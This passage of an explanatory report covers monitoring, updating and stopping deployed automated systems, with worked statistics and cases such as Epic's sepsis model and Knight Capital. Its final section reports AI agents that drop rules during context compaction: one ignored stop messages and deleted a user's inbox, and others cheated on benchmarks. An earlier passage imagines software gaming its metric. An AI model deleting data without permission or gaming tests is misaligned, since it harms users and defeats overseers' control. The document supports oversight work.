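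Part of the gap came from definitions. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that found a more basic problem. The model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection.

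Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, while the old version kept calculating scores that staff didn't see (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | First version | Second version |
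|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, though at most sites at least three-quarters of its alerts were still false. Results also depend heavily on the hospital. A threshold score of 14 caught 60 per cent of cases at Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed a threshold of 37. One hospital therefore can't safely copy another's settings. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were using the first, four years after the Michigan results.

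### One monitoring cycle

A hospital that monitored its own alerts could have found these problems without waiting for a journal article, but it would first have had to choose what to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible measurements into six categories. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The table applies the categories to sepsis alerts.

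| Category | Question | Possible measure for sepsis alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sepsis cases with an alert |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes when scores fail to reach a ward |
| Human factors | Is it clear to the people who use it, and of high quality? | Share of alerts that nurses dismiss unread |
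| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with patient data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Uses of the score that the hospital never approved |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Antibiotic use across the region |

Even a simple measure, such as the share of alerts that are correct, needs a precise definition. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, between 13 and 26 per cent of alerts were correct when each hospital stay counted once. The share fell to between 2 and 4 per cent when every 15-minute score counted separately and was correct only if sepsis followed within four hours.

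Next, the hospital needs a *baseline*, the results to expect while the system works properly. It could run the software for three months with the scores hidden from staff, so that they can't influence treatment. For example, the software might miss an average of 20 out of 50 sepsis cases a week, with a standard deviation of 4. A baseline measured only in summer might not suit the winter, when more patients have flu. The hospital should also record the software version, the threshold and the definition of sepsis, because a change in any of them can change the result.

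After launch, the hospital collects the scores, alerts, staff actions and patient outcomes. Reviewers should read a random sample of records that includes patients without alerts, because otherwise they will find few of the missed cases. Someone then tests whether the latest results differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain. If they do, an alarm goes to a named person.

The investigator should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. A laboratory may have renamed a blood test, so the software now receives blanks. If the data are intact, the hospital may have opened a cancer ward, or doctors may have started ordering tests earlier. Comparing wards and dates often narrows the search. If misses rose on one ward on the day it got new equipment, the model is probably not the cause. The investigator records the cause, and the hospital decides whether to change anything.

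A hospital monitoring an automated decision system should not automatically adopt the latest results as the new baseline. If a measure falls by 0.5 per cent a month and the hospital compares each month only with the one before, no comparison will look alarming, but after five years the measure will have fallen by 26 per cent.

### Measures to keep out of the objective

Some important measures are best left out of the system's goals because a measure tends to become less reliable once the system is told to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the hospital rewarded the software for the share of alerts that prove right, the software could raise that share by waiting to send alerts until a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which would make them less useful. An overseer could detect this with an oversight metric that played no part in the design, such as the time between an alert and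 the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

If the hospital leaves a measure out of the objective, the system will not account for something that matters. The hospital can limit this problem by putting one measure of early warning into the objective and keeping a separate one outside it, such as a quarterly review in which doctors read 100 randomly chosen records. The second measure is slower and more expensive, but the software has had no chance to exploit its weaknesses.

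An oversight metric can also become part of a system's objective if the company tests several versions and always keeps the one that scores best on that metric. User retention can become an objective in the same way. Tying a manager's bonus to the metric can have the same effect. The overseer can still use such a metric to reject a bad version, but should check any large improvement by another method.

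### The problem of looking every week

Statistical tests usually allow for some false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a test will wrongly report a change one time in 20 when nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for a single test, but a hospital that tests every week for a year has 52 chances to be wrong. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

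1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

The hospital should therefore expect to investigate two or three false alarms a year, and at least one in about 93 per cent of years. If it tracks 20 unrelated measures this way, it should expect one false alarm a week. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but also makes small, lasting changes much harder to detect.

The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids much of this trade-off by adding up evidence from week to week. To detect an increase, it uses the formula

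Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's result, μ₀ is the baseline average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the size of the change that matters. The total S starts at zero and can't fall below it. When S passes a limit h, the chart raises an alarm.

In the hospital example, the baseline is 20 missed cases a week. If an increase of 4 would matter, k is 2, so only the misses above 22 add to the total. The hospital sets h at 20, which is five standard deviations. In the run below, the software gets worse at the start of week 4.

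| Week | Missed cases | Change in total (missed − 22) | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 23 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 26 | +4 | 8 |
| 7 | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 26 | +4 | 12 |
| 9 | 25 | +3 | 15 |
| 10 | 26 | +4 | 19 |
| 11 | 25 | +3 | **22** |

The alarm comes in week 11. Testing each week separately, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would have required 27 missed cases in one week to raise an alarm, so it would not have raised one in any week.

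If the weekly counts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 18 years and takes about ten weeks on average to detect a rise from 20 to 24. A weekly test strict enough to give equally few false alarms would take about a year to detect the same rise. With h lowered to 16, the chart would detect the rise about two weeks sooner, but it would give a false alarm every six or seven years. The choice depends on how much harm two weeks of extra missed cases would do, so a statistician shouldn't make it alone.

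Another family of tests stays valid however often anyone checks the results. They work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the software has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it still missed 40 per cent of cases. Each missed case multiplies her money by 1.25, and each case the software catches multiplies it by 5/6. If nothing has changed, she neither gains nor loses on average, because 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game like this, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20.

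The hospital can therefore check her winnings after every patient and raise the alarm at $20, while keeping its risk of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent for as long as the software runs. If the software starts to miss half of all cases, she will typically need about 150 cases, or three weeks, to reach $20. But if the software works well for two years before it starts to fail, she will have lost almost everything by then and will take far longer to reach $20. The CUSUM doesn't have this weakness, because its total never falls below zero. Many operators will want the CUSUM for routine monitoring and the betting test for a trial that they may stop early.

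### Late outcomes

All these methods depend on knowing which predictions were right, and that can take a long time. The US lung score counts survival over five years after a transplant, so nobody can fully check a prediction from 2026 until 2031. One remedy is to track an outcome that is known sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days. The hospital can track how well the model predicts five-day survival and treat any decline as an early warning. It should still check the 30-day results when they arrive, because the model could become worse at predicting late deaths while remaining good at predicting early ones.

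When outcomes take time to appear, new decisions can look better than old ones. If a lender counts all defaults so far, its newest loans will usually seem the safest, because those borrowers have had the least time to default. The lender should compare loans at the same age, for example by counting defaults within the first 90 days of each loan.

### When treatment hides the outcome

If software predicts that a patient will become seriously ill and a doctor's treatment prevents the illness, the records show a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that the better a model is at preventing harm, the worse it will appear. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients.

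| | If nobody acted on the alerts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, patients who become ill | 40 | 10 |
| Patients without an alert who become ill | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 40% | 10% |
| Share of ill patients who had an alert | 80% | 50% |

A hospital that judged software only by its records might abandon a system that had kept 30 people well. In one simulation by Ansari and colleagues, the share of alerts that appeared correct was about 65 per cent lower than the share that really were correct, although the model had not changed.

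They propose adding the prevented cases back:

true share = observed share − CE / P(A)

CE is the change the software causes in the rate of illness among all patients, and P(A) is the share of patients with an alert. If doctors treated 20 of every 1,000 patients before the software and now treat 80, and treatment prevents illness in half the patients who receive it, the 60 extra treatments prevent 30 cases. CE is then −0.03, P(A) is 0.1, and the true share is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10, or 40 per cent.

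The method works only as well as the estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to obtain because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. It also assumes one prediction per patient, while the Epic model makes one every 15 minutes. The evidence for the method so far comes from simulations.

Alerts can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The 2026 test of the Epic model counted patients as having sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, it can contribute to the patient being counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this but thought a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version came into use.

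### Groups that an average hides

A good average can conceal a serious decline for a small group, as with the update that harmed people with an unusual disability. Patients with cancer could plausibly be such a group for sepsis alerts, since the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients.

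*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) suggests setting a maximum gap between the error rates of any two groups and requiring someone to act when the gap exceeds it. This is difficult when groups are small. A hospital that treats 100 cancer patients for sepsis each year sees about two a week, so it may take months to distinguish a real decline in performance from bad luck. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests 20 groups at the 5 per cent level, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each time. A practical approach is to name in advance a few groups for which there is a specific reason to worry, and to check surprising results in other groups against the next round of data.

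### Slow harms and long-running comparison groups

Some harms develop over years. Nurses may lose the habit of looking for sepsis themselves, or a feed may change what people expect from the news. To measure such harms, the operator needs a random holdout that lasts as long as the harms take to appear.

The operator of a feed could keep a random 1 per cent of users on a version frozen for two years, and survey both groups every few months. If 20 per cent of users say they feel worse informed, the operator needs about 25,000 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A large platform can collect that many, but a hospital usually can't. Unhappy users are more likely to leave, so the operator should also try to survey people who have left. Otherwise, the results will overstate how contented users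 are.

Ansari and colleagues note that withholding predictions from randomly chosen patients would give an unbiased check on a model's accuracy, but would become hard to defend once doctors routinely relied on the predictions. Hospitals can instead introduce a new version in some wards a few months before others. Every ward eventually gets the benefit, but the comparison ends when the last ward switches, so it can't reveal harms that take years to appear.

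### What practitioners find difficult

Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked people who monitor systems in operation what makes the work difficult. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 for federal employees, companies, academics and civil society groups, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme. The report gives total attendance as more than 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

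Participants said that when checking for drift, they often lacked agreed baselines and reliable answers to compare a system's output with. Logs were another obstacle. When one decision passes through several programs on different servers, each program may keep only part of the record, which can make it hard to reconstruct what happened. Outside companies that supply part of a system may share little about how they handle its data.

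Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A sensible interval depends on how quickly harm builds up and how soon outcomes are known. Weekly checks suit sepsis alerts, but a lender would learn little about defaults from them. Events such as a software update or a new group of users should prompt an extra check.

Incentives to monitor were also weak, because customers may not want to pay for it and companies have little reason to publicise incidents that could expose them to lawsuits. Participants also complained that there were no accepted standards for methods or measures, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. Without standards, two hospitals can both claim to monitor a model while doing very different things.

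These findings are informed opinions, mostly about generative AI. The number of comments on a theme shows what interested the participants, not how common or harmful a problem is.

### How much monitoring takes place

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of American hospitals surveyed used predictive AI within their patient record systems in 2024. Of those, 79 per cent said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58 per cent did so for all or most models. Another 18 per cent didn't know whether they did.

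Later work sometimes understates how many hospitals did such monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review published in October 2026, says that only 58.1 per cent did any, but that figure seems to be the share that monitored all or most of their models.

Even so, the survey probably gives too favourable a picture. About half of the hospitals replied, those that did were describing their own practices, and the question covered anything from a single check after launch to weekly testing. The many "don't know" answers are also worrying, because the questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. In 74 per cent of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating the models, so the groups may check each other's work or may each expect another to do the evaluation.

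Hospitals are adopting generative AI, which is harder to check than predictive systems. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77 per cent of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. A sepsis prediction eventually proves right or wrong, but a draft can leave out an important symptom and nothing that happens later may reveal the omission, so someone has to compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations.

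There is less evidence on government agencies. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets monitoring requirements for federal agencies, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that many agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms.

### Does monitoring intrude on privacy?

Monitoring can require more personal data than the system uses. To check whether a model works poorly for Black patients or people with disabilities, someone has to know which people belong to these groups. Chatbot logs may contain medical or sexual details. Hospitals could also use records of how quickly each nurse answers alerts to discipline nurses, who might then click on alerts without reading them.

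These are good reasons to limit monitoring, but much monitoring needs only totals. The CUSUM in the hospital example uses one number a week. In the 2026 study of the Epic model, each health system analysed its own records, and the researchers combined the results without sharing patient data between sites. Totals for very small groups can still identify people, so the hospital should combine those groups or report on them less often.

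Investigators sometimes need individual records to find out why an alarm went off. The hospital can give them access to a sample for a limited time and log who opened which record. Some privacy risk remains, and the operator has to weigh it against the harm that monitoring could prevent. The case for accepting that risk is much stronger for sepsis alerts than for a shop's product recommendations.

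### Alarms that nobody answers

Another objection is that monitoring achieves nothing if no one responds. In the 2026 study, staff would have had to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. People who receive that many false alerts may start to ignore them, and so may people who receive alarms about the software. One participant in the government workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

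An alarm that nobody acts on is still some evidence of what the operator knew. Internal warnings about Facebook's "angry" reaction later helped journalists reconstruct the company's delay, but they did not protect the people who saw harmful posts in the meantime.

The hospital should therefore decide how many alarms it can investigate before it sets its limits. If each investigation takes two days and the team has four days a month, it can handle two alarms a month. If the chart produces ten, people will learn to ignore it. Each alarm also needs someone responsible for it, a deadline, and a consequence for missing it. For example, if the medical director has not recorded a decision within 14 days, the alarm could go to the hospital's board.

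## Approving updates and stopping the system

When an investigation finds that a model is at fault, the operator can update the system or stop it. An update replaces the approved version, and a stop removes a service that people may need immediately. Changing the objective requires its own revision procedure, as the lung score showed, but most updates change only the model, its data or the software around it.

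### Approving something that will change

Regulators and managers approve a particular version of a system, which causes difficulty when the system later changes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but AI devices are likely to change throughout their use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

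Most rules allow small changes without a new approval, although these can add up to a large one. If every change needed approval, reviewers would struggle to keep up, and a company might leave a known fault in place to avoid applying again.

Suppose a hospital accepts a new version of its sepsis software if the share of cases it catches is at most 2 percentage points lower than that of the version it replaces. The hospital needs some allowance, because no test can prove two versions exactly equal. But if the first version catches 80 per cent of cases, five updates that each use the whole allowance will all pass and together bring the figure down to 70 per cent. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this *biocreep*. The hospital can prevent it by also setting a fixed minimum for every version, such as 78 per cent.

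A fixed standard covers only what the hospital measures. Over two years the supplier might also add a blood test to the inputs, extend the software from adults to teenagers, lower the alert threshold and have each alert draft an order for antibiotics. Each change may be sensible and well tested, but together they turn software that warned doctors about adults into software that also prepares treatment for teenagers, and nobody has considered whether to approve that. An overseer can catch this by comparing the current version with the approved one once or twice a year, even if each change in between was small.

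### A guarded update, stage by stage

Software companies usually release a risky update in stages. Take a bank whose software blocks card payments that look fraudulent.

In a *shadow trial*, the new version scores every payment while the old one still makes the decisions. The bank learns whether the new version crashes, runs too slowly or receives blank data, and how often the two versions disagree. Suppose that out of a million payments, the old version blocks 2,000 and the new one would block 2,600, with 1,500 in common. The bank can check the 1,100 payments that only the new version would have blocked, because they went through and customers will report the fraudulent ones. It can't check the 500 that only the old version blocked, because those payments never happened. It also can't learn how customers or fraudsters would react to the new version, because that version isn't making decisions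 yet.

In a *limited release*, or canary release, the new version makes real decisions for a small share of customers, perhaps 1 per cent. This limits any harm, but rare faults can easily escape notice. If a fault affects one payment in 100,000 and the limited release covers 10,000 payments, the bank has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it even once. After a full release, at a million payments a day, the fault would affect about ten payments daily.

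The bank then compares these customers with those still on the old version. If it assigned customers at random, those on the old version serve as a random holdout. A few weeks are too short to show slow effects, and the comparison may not show how fraudsters will adapt, because they have little reason to study a version that covers 1 per cent of cards. Before the release begins, the bank should write down which results would end it, because a team that has spent months on the update may otherwise find reasons to carry on.

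*Full release* can also happen in steps, such as 5, 25 and then 100 per cent of customers. The bank finds out only at the larger steps whether its servers can cope and how fraudsters adapt.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It restores the software but doesn't release payments the faulty version has already blocked, and that version's records stay in the training data until someone removes them. Rollback can also come too late. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages.

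*Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) tested a similar sequence in a simulation where software repeatedly redesigned a team of AI agents that managed investments. Each redesign had to beat the existing team in a shadow trial before a limited release with rollback. An update counted as a false promotion if its real average improvement did not exceed a margin set in advance. False promotions occurred at a rate of 3.4 per cent per update, against a target of 5 per cent.

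The target applied to each update separately. If the updates were independent, a system updated monthly would, at the target rate, have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one false promotion in two years. Some false promotions would be harmless, because the definition includes changes that make almost no difference. More seriously, the trial's score left out the risk of large losses, which only separate hard limits controlled. An update could therefore stay within those limits, pass the trial and still make the system worse overall.

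### Changes the FDA approves in advance

American companies normally have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets a company instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices and follows a December 2024 version.

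A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change, for example retraining the model on images from a new make of scanner. The modification protocol sets out the data, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how the company will release it. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

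In the 2024 version, the FDA asked for a few specific changes that a company can test. The plan should state how often updates will happen, whether they will be the same everywhere or adapted to each hospital, and whether a person or the software will carry them out. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that companies limit how far these can go. A company that departs from its plan, for instance by releasing an update that failed a required test, generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the device seized.

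Congress also dealt with part of the problem of accumulating changes. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the applicant must compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes. But once the FDA has cleared a changed version in a later application, other applicants can use that version for comparison. When the FDA reviews that later application, it will look at how the changed device performs, but it doesn't intend to review again whether each change made under the plan was adequate.

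One company used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to reach the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) as the original. This requirement prevents biocreep, in which small losses in performance add up over successive updates. The company also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients, which protects groups whose worse results an overall figure might hide.

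Few companies have followed this route. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. For 72 per cent of the plans, public documents mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts and a way of notifying users. The researchers called the low numbers a missed opportunity but could not explain them. Some makers may not intend to change their models, while others may want to make changes that they can't describe precisely enough in advance, such as responses to unforeseen drift.

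### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for planned changes. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it and must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider decided on in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

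*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must describe those changes. A provider might list the permitted data sources, the tests and the lowest acceptable accuracy, or it might write only that the model "will retrain on new data to maintain performance", which would cover almost any change.

Vague wording is riskier in the EU than under the FDA's procedure. The FDA reads each plan before a company can use it. In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own plans. A credit-scoring plan, for example, might have no reader outside the company until an authority investigates a complaint. Medical AI is generally an exception, because an independent body checks the riskier devices.

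These duties can also fall on customers. For example, a bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought legally becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations.

### What replaced SR 11-7

American banks don't need a regulator's permission for most changes to their models. Regulators instead examine how each bank manages its models as a whole. For fifteen years they worked from SR 11-7, a document that the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued in April 2011. The two agencies asked banks to validate models before use, validate important changes and review every model at least once a year.

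On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main principles. Banks should generally validate a model before its first use and monitor it afterwards. Experts who are independent of the developers and senior enough to force changes should challenge it throughout its life. Banks should also consider the combined risks of their models, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. If a bank urgently needs a model before it has finished validating it, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely, much as in a limited release.

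But the new guidance is looser. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and how often they validate a model can depend on its purpose and how much it changes. The regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

The guidance also defines a model narrowly. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, which is also a reason to supervise them closely. Banks must choose their own controls for these systems. The definition also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it probably wouldn't cover an averaging rule like Robodebt's or the order-routing software that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million.

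### Knight Capital

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how an update went wrong there on 1 August 2012. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The software that failed split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the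 same time.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked his work. Releasing the code in stages probably gave little protection, because the code was meant to handle orders for the exchange's programme, which did not start until 1 August.

That morning, from about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. This also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while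 the price moved by over 10 per cent.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The screen they were watching did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they rolled back the update on the seven servers that were working correctly, without knowing what the older version would do, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

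The loss was about $10 million per minute of trading. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it, and that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a rule that already required brokers to have controls against such errors.

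### Kill functions and circuit breakers

A 2017 EU regulation requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. To use it selectively, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Firms must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts generated within five seconds, and release new algorithms under preset limits, for example on the number and value of orders.

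A kill function alone would not have saved Knight, because it cancels only orders that haven't yet become trades. Knight also needed to stop the software from sending new orders.

Once a year, each firm must assess its trading systems, algorithms and controls. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. Such reviews can achieve little. Knight reviewed its controls too, but the SEC found that the initial assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight's reviewers never considered what would happen if the order-routing software malfunctioned. An annual assessment is more useful if the firm starts from possible failures and works out what would stop each one.

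*Circuit breakers* halt trading for everyone, whoever caused the problem. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither of these pauses applies late in the day. At 20 per cent the market closes until the next day. Separate rules pause trading in a single stock, usually for five minutes, when its price moves too far too fast. A pause gives people time to find errors and decide what they are willing to pay.

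A halt can also spread harm. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on its first day and, three days later, closed it again after less than half an hour of trading. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to value funds that held halted shares.

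### When to stop

Other systems can't close the way a market can. If a benefits agency stops its payment software because it underpays one claimant in a hundred, the other 99 may go without money too. Donated lungs don't stay usable long enough for a committee to investigate how patients were ranked. A hospital that switches off its sepsis alerts depends on nurses who may be out of practice at spotting sepsis themselves.

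An operator therefore has to compare the cost of stopping with the cost of carrying on. Suppose that $20,000 of fraud an hour gets through when the bank's software is off, and that a faulty version would cost $200,000 an hour in blocked payments and missed fraud. If p is the probability that the software is faulty, the bank should stop it when

200,000 × p > 20,000

that is, when p is above 10 per cent. Staff who wait until they are sure will usually wait too long. If the bank has a simple backup rule that reduces the fraud during a stop to $5,000 an hour, it should stop the software at a probability of just 2.5 per cent. A better fallback thus lets an operator act on weaker evidence.

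### What a workable stop needs

Someone on duty must have the authority to stop the system without permission from the people who profit from it. The operator should also promise not to punish anyone for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise the person on duty has a reason to wait, because they will be blamed for an outage.

The *trigger* should be a measurable limit that the operator sets in advance. How far to automate it depends on how quickly harm builds up. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute discussion would have cost about $50 million, so the $2 million limit should have blocked further orders automatically. If a hospital's software slowly starts to miss more cases, the hospital can let a doctor decide whether to stop it. In some systems, the stop must also halt work already under way, such as tasks that an AI agent has passed to other programs.

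The *fallback* is what happens while the system is off. A feed can show posts in chronological order, and a benefits agency can pay everyone the same amount as last month. If people have to take over, the operator should check how many cases they can handle. If software decides 20,000 cases a day, ten clerks who each decide 50 can handle only 2.5 per cent of them, so the operator needs to choose beforehand which cases the clerks will take first. The operator may also be able to stop only the faulty part, such as the alerts on one ward.

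A *rehearsal* shows whether the stop works, whether the old version still runs and whether anyone remembers how to do the job by hand. Rehearsals also carry risks, so they should include the return to normal operation. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

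The operator also needs *conditions for restarting*, because pressure to resume will start as soon as customers complain. At a minimum, the operator should identify the cause, test the repair and correct the decisions that the fault affected. Someone outside the team that wants the system back should confirm that these steps are complete. The system can then return through a limited release, like any other update. The operator should also label the data from the stop. If the bank's software was off for a week, that week's records contain far more successful fraud than usual, and a model retrained on them without a label might start blocking too many payments.

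## AI agents with standing goals

An *AI agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a payment account, and can work for hours or days with little supervision. Its objective is usually an instruction in ordinary words, such as "keep the museum shop stocked and profitable", rather than a formula. By contrast, when a bank rolls back its fraud software, it knows which objective the old version pursued, because engineers wrote that objective as a formula.

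At each step, the software around the model sends it a text of limited length, called the *context*, which contains the instruction, a history of the work so far and the latest results from its tools. The model replies with the next action. It therefore interprets the goal anew at every step, in light of everything else in the context. Even if nobody edits the instruction, the agent can end up pursuing a different goal because software shortened the history, the agent stored misleading notes, messages or files pushed it towards another aim, or the supplier replaced the model.

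### Summaries that lose the rules

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The agent continued despite several messages telling it to stop and, according to Fortune (Goldman, 2026), deleted the whole inbox.

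In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with an openly available model. The agent never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule requiring permission. Repeating the rule in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13.

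Newer models also drop rules from their summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

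The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early compaction happened, because the agents could reread their files to see what they had built. An operator who watched only the scores would not notice that the rules were missing. The cheating began before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused it.

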